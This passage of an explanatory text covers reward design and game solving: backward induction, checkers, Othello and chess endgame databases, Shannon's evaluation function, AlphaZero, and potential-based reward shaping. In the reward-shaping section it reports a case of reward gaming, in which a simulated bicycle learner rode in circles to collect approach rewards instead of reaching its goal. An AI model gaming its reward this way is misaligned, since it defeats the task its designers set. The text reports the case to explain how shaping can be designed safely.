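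Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start instead with preferences over whole histories. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a function *u* that gives each history a number. The reward for a step *t* after a history *h* can then be the change in utility:

r(*t*; *h*) = u(*h* followed by *t*) - u(*h*).

If the empty history has a utility of zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This always works, but calculating the reward may require remembering the entire past.

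Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. Roughly, an earlier step may reduce the difference in value between two ways of continuing, but may not change which is better. The robot's task breaks this axiom because a low note is better after a high note, and a high note is better after a low one.

Other researchers have looked for the exact conditions under which rewards are enough. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a sum of rewards may not be enough even if the preferences are Markovian, and the agent may also need a signal that multiplies rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters.

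Adding memory does not make every goal expressible. For example, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can't represent a goal under which some outcomes are incomparable. Any two numbers can be compared, so a reward has to rank the outcomes or treat them as equally good.

### Reward machines

The robot needs to remember only one note, not everything that has happened. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on rewards that depend on the past, observes that people often find it hard to hand-design a set of states that records the right amount of history. A *reward machine* adds only the memory a task requires.

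*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and its current state determines which rewards are available. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to "has coffee" when the robot picks some up. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward.

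The robot's location and the machine's state together determine the reward for entering the office, which the location alone does not. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a task with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem in which each state pairs the state of the world with the state of the machine. Standard learning methods can then solve it if the agent bases its choices on both parts. In an office with 100 locations, the task's two unfinished stages give at most 200 pairs.

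A machine with a finite number of states can't count without limit, so it can't give a different reward for every possible number of visits to a room. It can count up to a fixed number, which is enough for the 75-move rule. It could also track repeated chess positions, since the number of positions is finite, but it would need an impractical number of internal states.

The original machines always give the same reward for the same sequence of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises them to rewards that vary at random. A machine can also help when the agent cannot observe the whole environment. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that with a suitable machine, which it calls "perfect", the latest observation and the machine's state are together enough to predict what comes next.

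### Does the past bring the player back in?

Draws by repetition can make planning take more computation, but they don't make the chess objective agent-dependent. The same moves and claims by both sides always give the same result, whoever makes them. This holds even when a player claims a draw based on a move they haven't made yet, because their intention to repeat the position counts only once they write the move down and declare it.

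Another example from Abel and colleagues, however, involves two policies that behave identically except in a state the agent never reaches, and a task for which only one of them is acceptable. No record of the past could justify scoring these policies differently, just as none could for "D, then G" and "D, then H" in Osborne's game.

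## Why does a fixed score for each final position make planning tractable?

If the score of every final position is known, a planner can start from those positions and work backwards. It calculates the value of the positions one move from the end, then of the positions whose moves all lead to ones it has already valued, and continues until it reaches the start. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

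### Solving the stone game

In the stone game, each move removes two or three stones. Let *v*(*n*) be the value of a pile of *n* stones to the player whose turn it is. The rules give two values immediately: *v*(0) = -1, because the opponent has just taken the last stone and won, and *v*(1) = 0, because a single leftover stone is a draw. For larger piles, whatever one player gains the other loses, so

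*v*(*n*) = max(-*v*(*n* - 2), -*v*(*n* - 3)).

With two stones, only the first option is available. The values for small piles are:

| Pile | If you take two | If you take three | Result for the player to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | not possible | not possible | lost |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | drawn |
| 2 | opponent has lost | not possible | won |
| 3 | draw | opponent has lost | won |
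| 4 | opponent wins | draw | drawn |
| 5 | opponent wins | opponent wins | lost |
| 6 | draw | opponent wins | drawn |
| 7 | opponent loses | draw | won |

From seven stones, a player wins by taking two, which leaves the opponent with five. Taking three leaves four and allows a draw.

Each pile's result depends only on the results for piles two and three stones smaller, so any three results in a row determine all the later ones. The results for 5, 6 and 7 stones match those for 0, 1 and 2, so the pattern repeats every five stones. A pile of 1,000,003 stones therefore has the same result as a pile of three, and the winning move is again to take three.

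A program can do the same calculation with the Python functions given earlier for this game:

```python
from functools import lru_cache

@lru_cache(maxsize=None)
def value(state):
    pile, turn = state
    if terminal(state):
        return score(state, turn)
    return max(-value(result(state, k)) for k in legal(state))
```

The line that begins with `@` makes Python store each answer and look it up if the same state comes up again. Without that line, the program would give the same answers but would follow every possible sequence of moves to its end. From seven stones there are only five sequences, but from 40 stones there are 55,405, and from 100 there are about 1.18 trillion. A pile that starts with 40 stones can have at most 41 sizes, and one that starts with 100 can have at most 101. (The program may store each size twice, once for each player's turn, although the value is the same.)

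### Where the fixed score matters

The function `value` depends only on the state. Starting from 40 stones, the players can reach 35 by taking two and then three, or three and then two. Either way, the same player moves next, the same moves are available, and every ending has the same score, so one stored number is correct for both paths.

The value of 35 stones also does not depend on the planner's forecast of its result from 40, or on what it would have done with a pile it never reached. If a player's score were instead the result minus the value of the 40-stone starting pile, the program would need that value to score an empty pile, but it calculates that value last.

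Adding earlier moves to the state, for example to detect draws by repetition, does not cause this difficulty, because the scores are still known before the planner starts.

### When the players are not direct opponents

Backward induction also works when one player's gain is not the other's loss. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes it as a procedure on a game tree, a diagram that branches at every decision point. The procedure finds a decision point whose options all end the game and selects the option with the highest payoff for the player to move. It then replaces the decision point with that option's payoffs, and repeats until only the starting point is left.

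In the entry game from the first section, once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting, so it acquiesces. The challenger therefore expects 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters. The incumbent would have liked the challenger to believe it would fight, but carrying out that threat would give the incumbent 0 instead of 1.

When a player's best moves tie, a single number can be insufficient to describe a position's value. Apt and Simon's example is the *ultimatum game*, in which player 1 demands a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, and player 2 either accepts and keeps the rest or rejects and leaves both with nothing. If player 1 demands 100, player 2 gets nothing either way. If player 2 would accept that demand, player 1 should make it, and otherwise should demand 99. Both solutions are consistent with backward induction, but they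 give player 1 different payoffs. This can't happen in chess or the stone game, because two outcomes that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other.

The procedure also assumes that the other player will choose well. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns to stop or continue. One version in Apt and Simon's tutorial has six turns:

| Who stops, and when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
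| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1, turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2, turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1, turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2, turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Player 1, turn 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Player 2, turn 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |

On the last turn, player 2 prefers 6 to 5 and stops. Player 1 would therefore stop on turn 5, since 5 is better than 4, and the same reasoning applies back to the first turn. The players end up with 1 and 0, when they could have had 6 and 5. According to *Game Theory 2024* (Endriss, 2024), people rarely play this way. If player 1 expects player 2 to continue at least once, stopping immediately is a mistake.

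In chess or the stone game, the value is the result a player can guarantee against any opponent. For example, a player who takes two from seven stones and keeps playing correctly will win however the opponent plays. The value in the centipede game is a prediction that holds only if each player is right about what the other will do.

### Zermelo's theorem

In a finite game where two players take turns, can see everything and can only win, lose or draw, either the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or both can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this *Zermelo's theorem*, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913.

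Apt and Simon give a short proof, starting with games between White and Black that have no draws. If the game is already over, one of them has won. Otherwise, assume that the theorem holds for every position one move later, and suppose that it is White's turn. If some move leads to a position where White can force a win, White plays it and wins. If there is no such move, Black can force a win whatever White plays. The same argument works when it is Black's turn.

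To allow draws, change the scores and apply this result twice:

1. Count every draw as a win for Black. Then either White can force a win in the changed game, which is also a win in the original, or Black can force at least a draw in the original.
2. Count every draw as a win for White. Then either Black can force a win in the original game, or White can force at least a draw.

If neither player can force a win, the second option in each statement must hold, so both players can force at least a draw. Endriss notes that the theorem applies to chess only with a rule that makes endless repetition a draw.

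Zermelo's own paper was about something slightly different. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated it into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that most modern descriptions of it are at least partly wrong. Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position could be defined mathematically, without "subjective-psychological notions such as the 'perfect player'". He called a position winning for White if, whatever Black plays, White has replies that lead to a win within a certain number of moves. This definition does not depend on either player's ability or expectations.

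He was more interested in how long a win could take. He claimed that White never needs more moves to win than there are positions in the game. He argued that if a position occurred twice on the way to a win, White could have played the first time as he did the second, and won sooner. Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that this assumes Black would also play the same way both times.

Zermelo replied with a better argument, which Larson (2008) explains in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*. He grouped the positions where it is White's turn by the number of moves White needs to force a win. If White needs five moves from some position, then after White's best first move, Black must have a reply from which White needs exactly four. If every reply let White win in three, White would have needed only four moves. So if the group for five contains a position, so do the groups for four, three,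 two and one. Since each group contains at least one position, White can't need more moves than there are positions with White to move.

Zermelo's 1913 paper did not use backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker think the first proof to use it was in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Larson adds that Zermelo's paper asserts the modern theorem, "in a roundabout manner", but leaves out a step. Zermelo assumed without proof that if White can't be sure of surviving until a given move, Black can force a win before then. This assumption is close to the theorem itself, and it can be proved by arguing from one position to the next. László Kalmár first stated the theorem clearly, and proved it, in a 1928/29 paper. He also proved Zermelo's original idea that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position.

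The theorem does not show which of the three cases applies to chess. Zermelo remarked that if anyone settled this exactly, chess would no longer really be a game.

The theorem and its proof still work for some games where the algorithm fails. Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, consider games in which a player can have infinitely many moves to choose from, such as an ultimatum game where player 1 can demand any real number from 0 to 100. A program that worked backwards would never finish valuing player 2's replies. Zermelo's theorem still holds for win, lose or draw games of this kind, provided every play is finite.

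### Leaving out moves that can't matter

The stone program computes a value for every state that can arise. *Alpha-beta pruning* finds the value of the starting position while skipping many of the other states. Suppose a program using it has found a move that guarantees White a draw. The program then tries a second move and finds that Black has a winning reply. It doesn't need to look at Black's other replies, because the second move is already worse for White than the first.

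Planning relies on a fixed score because the program compares results from different parts of the game. A draw that follows one move has to be worth the same as a draw that follows another.

If each position has *b* moves, a search *d* moves deep involves about *b*^*d* positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues note in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that alpha-beta search needs to examine only about *b*^(*d*/2) of them in the best case. With ten moves per position and a depth of ten, that reduces ten billion positions to about 100,000. The saving is greatest when the program tries the best move first, so the quality of its guesses about moves affects how fast the search runs but not the answer it reaches.

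### Retrograde analysis

Alpha-beta starts from the current position and looks forwards. *Retrograde analysis* starts from all the final positions at once and uses the moves in reverse. It works like this:

1. List every position, including whose turn it is, and count the legal moves in each.
2. Label the finished games that are won or lost.
3. For each newly labelled position, find every position that leads to it in one move. If the player to move in the labelled position has lost, label the earlier position a win, since the player there can choose that move.
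4. If the player to move in the labelled position can win, subtract one from the earlier position's count of moves. When the count reaches zero, every move there lets the opponent win, so label that position a loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to label. All the remaining positions are draws.

The last step is correct because a player in an unlabelled position has no winning move, but always has at least one that doesn't lose. Both players can therefore avoid losing, even if the game goes on forever.

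Working backward from final positions avoids the error in the previous section's game, where a forward search wrongly labelled A a loss. The first player loses at D, and the opponent can move there from B, so B is lost for the first player. The first player wins at G and can move there from E, so E is won. The opponent's only move from H leads to E, so H is won too. The first player's only move from F leads to H, and the opponent's only move from C leads to F, so F and C are both won. The first player can move from A to C, so A is won. This method doesn't need to record any history, because every label comes from the end of a game, not from a repetition.

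The method needs to examine each move only once, so the work is proportional to the number of positions and moves. But it needs a fixed result for repetitions, such as a draw. It would not work unchanged for Go under the super-ko rule.

The main drawback is memory use, since the program has to store a label for every position. Programmers reduce memory use by dividing the game into parts. In chess and checkers, captures only remove pieces, so a program can solve all positions with two pieces, then use those results to solve positions with three, and so on.

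### Checkers

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if they know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it. It is *weakly solved* if they also have a strategy that achieves it from the start, and *strongly solved* if they know the result of every position. The board game Hex is only ultra-weakly solved on large boards, because the first player can win on a board of any size but nobody knows the winning strategy for large ones.

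Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta weakly solved standard 8 by 8 checkers (draughts), which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. They began in 1989, stopped for several years because the problem was too hard, resumed in 2001, and announced in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw.

They used retrograde analysis for every position with ten pieces or fewer. The number of positions grows quickly with the number of pieces:

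| Pieces | Positions with exactly that many pieces |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6,972 |
| 4 | 7,092,774 |
| 6 | 2,503,611,964 |
| 8 | 406,309,208,481 |
| 10 | 34,778,882,769,216 |

The complete database contains 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. It covers only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. The positions for up to eight pieces took years to calculate the first time, but in 2001 the team repeated the calculation in a month.

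A forward search then connected the starting position to the database. It combined alpha-beta with a method that looks for the positions that are easiest to prove. Forced captures helped by quickly reducing the number of pieces to ten. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. They estimate that the forward search examined about 10^14 positions.

Neither method would have been enough alone. The team estimates that a database of every position would need about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. Alpha-beta search alone would have had to examine about 10^21 positions, even under assumptions the team describes as unreasonably optimistic.

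The proof shows how to avoid losing from the start, but it does not always show how to win after an opponent makes a mistake. It also depends on a very long computation. The team checked the results for consistency and had some of them independently verified. They argue that an error deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the final result.

### Othello

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims that Othello on the standard board is also a draw. It estimates that the game has about 10^28 positions, roughly 20 million times as many as checkers.

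Takizawa first used an Othello program, Edax, to estimate the results of nearly three million early positions, in which 50 of the 64 squares are empty. He then chose 2,587 of these whose predicted results, if all proven, would prove that the game is a draw. Proving them required solving about 1.5 billion later positions, with 36 empty squares. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. At the speed he reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed more than 1,300 years.

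Much of that effort went into positions where one player seemed far ahead. A strong program can predict the winner of such a position with near certainty, but a proof has to cover every defence. Takizawa found that some of these proofs took surprisingly long, possibly because Edax is bad at estimating positions that rarely occur in real games.

The claim needs more caution than the checkers result. The blog Computational Complexity (2023) pointed out that nobody had independently verified or refereed the work. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (March 2024), an article in the Japanese computing magazine 情報処理, gave a similar warning. Takizawa published his code and data so that others could repeat the calculation. He says hardware errors are unlikely to have changed the result. He also says his work only just qualifies as a weak solution, because his program may need a lot of computation to choose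 its moves in some positions.

### Chess endings

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but retrograde analysis has strongly solved endings with few pieces, producing databases called *endgame tablebases*. Since 2018, the Syzygy tablebases have covered every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, except those in which castling is still possible. They contain about 424 trillion positions in roughly 18 terabytes. Marc Bourzutschky and others have calculated parts of the eight-piece tables, but the complete set would be far larger.

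In one seven-piece position in these tables, forcing checkmate takes 549 moves against the best defence. Many long wins become draws under the 50-move rule, so the Syzygy tables mark them separately. For each win, they store how long it takes to reach the next capture or pawn move, which a program can compare with the number of moves left under the rule. The tables therefore don't need a different version of each position for every possible move count.

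The different results show how much of each game people have solved:

| Game | Possible positions | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | draw, with a strategy for both sides |
| Othello | about 10^28 | draw, according to Takizawa |
| Chess with up to seven pieces | about 4 × 10^14 | result of every position |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | unknown |

Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but says solving it may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology.

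### Branches that did not happen

Backward induction can also handle chance. At a coin toss or a dice roll, a branch with probability *p* and value *x* contributes *p* × *x* to the expected utility. Increasing *x* always increases the total, so the planner can choose the best option in each branch without considering the others.

People's preferences do not always work this way. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people they asked preferred a guaranteed prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. But most preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

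Suppose someone prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. They enter a lottery with a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, they can choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. In advance, they plan to gamble, because they prefer an overall 20% chance of 4,000 to an overall 25% chance of 3,000. Backward induction evaluates the later choice by itself and selects the certain 3,000, so it produces a plan that the person considered worse at the start.

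This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, they prefer the certain prize when u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the comparison they make in advance, so they always have the same preference in both cases.

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Peter Hammond studied rules for choosing in any finite decision tree. He required that only the possible consequences matter, and that the choice at each point be the same as if the tree began there. He proved that such a rule must satisfy the *independence axiom*, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If the rule is also continuous, it must maximise expected utility. Backward induction then gives the same choices as the best plan made in advance,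 because preferences at each point ignore the branches that did not occur.

Mark Machina objected in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989) that Hammond's first requirement assumes what it is supposed to support. If someone cares about risks as a whole, a risk they have already faced may still matter to them, even though the outcome they risked didn't happen. Machina's example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another, arguing that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has already had his chance.

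Suppose a mother must give a treat to either Abigail or Benjamin, and she scores a plan by 4*p*(1 - *p*), where *p* is the probability that Abigail gets it. A fair coin toss scores 1, and a certain decision for either child scores 0. If Abigail wins the toss and the mother considers only the future, she will want to toss again, and she will want the same after every later toss. But if she remembers that Benjamin could have won, she gives Abigail the treat as planned.

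Machina is right that the mother can keep to her plan without contradicting herself, but she can no longer value each branch separately. Giving the treat to Abigail after heads is fair only if she would have given it to Benjamin after tails. Adding the history to the state doesn't make separate valuation possible, because the history includes the coin coming up heads but not what she would have done after tails.

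If a plan has 20 separate choices in different branches, with two options each, backward induction takes 20 comparisons. But if the choices can affect one another's value in any way, the planner may have to compare all 2^20 (1,048,576) plans.

### How quickly the number of states grows

A fixed score for each final position makes it possible to plan with work proportional to the number of states, but there can still be far too many states. Each square of a chessboard is empty or contains one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives at most 13^(*n* × *n*) arrangements on an *n* by *n* board. This is about 10^28 for a 5 by 5 board and 10^71 for an 8 by 8 board. Most of these are impossible in a real game, but the number of possible ones also grows very quickly with board size.

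Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. They considered chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards and no 50-move rule. Deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is then *EXPTIME-complete*. A program can solve it in exponential time, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently translated into it. Some of those problems can't be solved in polynomial time, so this one can't either, and no search method can be fast for every position on every size of board.

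The length of a game affects this result. In Othello, every move fills a square, so a game on an *n* by *n* board has at most *n* × *n* moves, not counting passes. A program can search such a game by storing only the current line of play, so the search needs little memory but may take a very long time. Generalised Othello is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers do not know whether every problem in that class can be solved quickly, though few expect so.

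These theorems describe how difficulty grows with the board, so they do not determine how hard one particular board is. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports that chess on a 5 by 5 board is a draw. Most of the work ran on ordinary laptops, and the proof is short enough for a person to check. A game can also have a pattern that makes a large table unnecessary. In the stone game, a player needs only the remainder after dividing the pile by five. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem rules out a comparably fast rule that works for chess on every size of board, but it does not rule out one for the ordinary 8 by 8 board.

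## How does a program plan when it cannot search to the end of the game?

A chess program can rarely follow every line of play to checkmate or a draw, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates which player has the advantage in the positions it reaches. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described this method, and most chess programs still use some version of it.

### Shannon's two functions

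Shannon began with an exact function *f*(*P*) that gives a position *P* the value +1 if White can force a win, -1 if Black can, and 0 if neither can. Backward induction produces these values. A machine that could compute them would need to look only one move ahead, trying each legal move and choosing the one with the best value. For Nim, in which players take matches from several piles, a short calculation with binary numbers is enough to find the value of a position, and Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly.

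Shannon thought that nobody would ever find such a shortcut for chess. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can go about 1,000 ways, and a 40-move game about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked a million games per second would need about 3 × 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but far too low.)

He therefore proposed a second function, which only estimates how good a position is for White. It adds up points for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's:

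| What a side has | Points for each |
| --- | --- |
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in a pawn, of three kinds | -0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

Shannon described the last two values as rough estimates and said that a real program should include many more terms.

Programmers call a formula like this an *evaluation function*. It has many possible values, while the exact function has only three, and the finer distinctions help a player who makes mistakes. White may have a forced win whether ahead by a queen or only by a pawn, but the position with the extra queen is much easier to win.

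The 200 points for a king represent checkmate. A player who promoted all eight pawns to queens would have only 103 points of other pieces, so nothing can make up for losing the king. With the chess functions from earlier, a program can instead score the end of the game directly:

```python
def search(state, depth):
    if terminal(state):
        return 1000 * score(state, state.turn)
    if depth == 0:
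        return evaluate(state)
    return max(-search(result(state, m), depth - 1)
               for m in legal(state))
```

The function `evaluate` is Shannon's formula without the kings, from the point of view of the player to move. The program uses it only where the search stops before the game is over. In both of the earlier positions where White had a king and queen against Black's king in the corner, White is nine points ahead, but one is checkmate and the other is stalemate, and only `score` distinguishes them.

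An evaluation function is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen takes Black's queen and the search stops there, White appears to be nine points ahead, even if Black can recapture immediately. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the position is quiet. He also wanted the program to skip unpromising moves, because examining every line three moves deep for each side would take about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one microsecond each. Modern chess engines such as Stockfish do both and also use alpha-beta pruning.

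### Testing a rule of thumb

The rules of chess don't assign points to the pieces. Nine points for a queen is a guess about what helps a player win, and anyone can test it, because the rules determine who has won. One test is to collect finished games in which one side was a queen ahead and count how often that side won. Another is to change the 9 to an 8 and play the new program against the old one. (Both tests assume that nobody has altered the records of the games.)

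Small improvements take many games to detect. If a new version of a program scores 55% against the old one over 100 games without draws, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the new version might be worse. Over 1,000 games, the margin is about 3 points.

Shannon suggested that a second program could adjust the coefficients automatically and keep the ones that won most often, although he thought the methods he had considered were not very practical. Later programmers made the idea work. Silver and colleagues mention a program by Don Beal and Martin Smith that started with random values for the chess pieces and learned better ones by playing against itself. Another program, Meep, used a weighted sum of the position's features, much as Shannon did. Its weights also started at random, and after training it won 13 of 15 games against international masters.

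Chess players usually measure strength with *Elo ratings*, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) used these ratings to compare chess engines that AI coding agents had written. The engines' ratings ranged from a few hundred to about 2096. The stronger engines had usually played test games against more versions of Stockfish during development. The testing may have made them stronger, or the agents may have tested the more promising engines more thoroughly.

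Go was harder because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it by hand. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, programs had to learn one, first from human games and later from games against themselves.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of Shannon's formula. For each position *s*, the network produces a list of move probabilities **p** and a number *v*, which is an estimate of the final result for the player to move. The network's weights start at random, so its first estimates are useless. Training repeats these steps:

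1. From the current position, the program simulates 800 lines of play. In each one, it favours moves that have a high probability in **p**, have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or have had few tries. When it reaches a new position, it stops and uses *v*, unless the game is over, in which case it uses the score under the rules.
2. It chooses a real move at random, with probabilities **π** proportional to how many simulations began with each move. Some added noise ensures that it also tries moves the network considers bad.
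3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, then scores the final position. The result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that *v* is closer to *z*, and **p** is closer to **π**, in the positions from the games.
5. It plays new games with the updated network.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is

l = (z - v)² - **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

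The first term penalises bad predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third discourages large weights θ. Suppose a position occurs in four games, of which the player to move wins two, draws one and loses one. The squared errors add up to 5 if *v* is 1 and 3 if *v* is 0. They are smallest, at 2.75, when *v* is the average result, 0.25. Training therefore pushes *v* towards the average of *z* over the games that pass through the position.

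Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero knew the rules but had no human games or advice to learn from. It stopped very long chess and shogi games and counted them as draws, a small change to the rules that applies equally to any player.

In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported these results from matches of 100 games:

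| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | none | 40 |

The chess match is difficult to interpret because the two programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four specialised chips, and Stockfish used 64 ordinary processor threads. Stockfish still examined far more positions, about 70 million per second compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero.

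Silver and colleagues suggested that their search suited a neural network because it averages many estimates, so errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search can pass the largest error back to the starting position. Even if they are right, alpha-beta programs have not fallen behind. Stockfish later replaced its handwritten evaluation function with a neural network and kept its alpha-beta search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its April 2026 rating as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Learning the evaluation function has proved useful with both kinds of search.

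### The estimate depends on the players

AlphaZero's estimate *v* depends on how the players in its training games chose their moves, while the rule that turns a final position into *z* does not. The stone game, in which players take two or three stones and whoever takes the last one wins, is small enough to show the difference exactly. This table gives the average result for the player to move:

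| Pile | Both players move at random | Both players play perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | -0.75 | -1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.625 | 1 |

With four stones, for example, taking three leaves one stone, which is a draw, while taking two lets the opponent take the rest and win. A random player makes each move half the time and averages -0.5, while a perfect player always draws. The game is over with zero stones or one, so those two rows would be the same for any players.

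A program that learned only from random games would learn the estimates in the middle column. Many of these differ from the values under perfect play, but for every pile up to seven, choosing the move with the best estimate is still perfect play. With seven stones, for example, leaving the opponent five is worth 0.75 and leaving four is worth 0.5, so the program takes two, which is the winning move. If the program then plays new games this way and averages their results, it learns the values in the right-hand column.

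AlphaZero improves in a similar way, but without the same guarantee. Its network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of chess positions, and its estimates can be badly wrong in positions that rarely occur in its games. More games can correct these errors because the final scores stay fixed while the estimates and the policy change.

The estimate is also never part of the goal. The training formula includes the error *z* - *v*, but only to adjust the network. A win counts as 1 whether or not the network predicted it, and AlphaZero doesn't choose moves to make its predictions more accurate.

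### Rewards along the way

A learner scored only at the end of the game may need many games to find out which moves helped. A designer might therefore add smaller rewards during play, such as points for capturing pieces. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. But the learner may then pursue these rewards even when doing so makes it less likely to win.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, earning a reward each time it headed towards the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of bonus that avoids this problem.

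Choose any fixed function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s'*, give it the bonus

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') - Φ(s),

where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward after *t* steps counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, and there is no discounting if γ is 1.

Suppose a play passes through the states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T. The bonuses add up to

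[γΦ(s_1) - Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) - Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) - Φ(s_2)] + ...

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. Only two terms remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) - Φ(s_0).

If the potential is zero in every terminal state, the total is -Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Every play from that state therefore loses the same amount, and so does every average over plays, so a policy that was best before the change is still best after it. In a process that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is less than 1 and Φ has a limited range.

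Suppose White and Black have equal material. White can either give checkmate with a quiet move or capture a queen and then a rook, after which Black can force a draw. One designer adds 0.1 for each point of material White captures. Another uses a potential equal to 0.1 times White's lead in material, and the potential becomes zero when the game ends. Neither discounts future rewards.

| | Checkmate | Two captures, then a draw |
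| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of the game | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus for captures | 0 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Total with capture bonus | 1 | 1.4 |
| Bonus from the potential | 0 | 0.9 + 0.5 - 1.4 = 0 |
| Total with potential | 1 | 0 |

The capture bonus makes White prefer the draw. The potential also rewards White for each capture, but it takes the 1.4 back when the game ends. If the second designer forgot to set the potential to zero in final positions, White would keep the 1.4 and again prefer the draw.

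A smaller capture bonus is safer, but it can still change which move is best. In this example, White would choose checkmate if the bonus were below 1/14 per point, or about 0.07. In another position, the same bonus could make a safe way to collect pieces score higher than a risky win. Ng and colleagues proved that potentials are the only added rewards guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out which changes to the reward preserve the best policies in a given task.

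The three-state process from the first section shows the same difference. When the designer changed the reward in the intermediate state from -1 to 5, the agent stayed there forever. With an undiscounted potential, the agent would instead gain a reward once for entering the state, gain nothing for staying, and lose that reward when it left for the goal, so it would have no new reason to stay.

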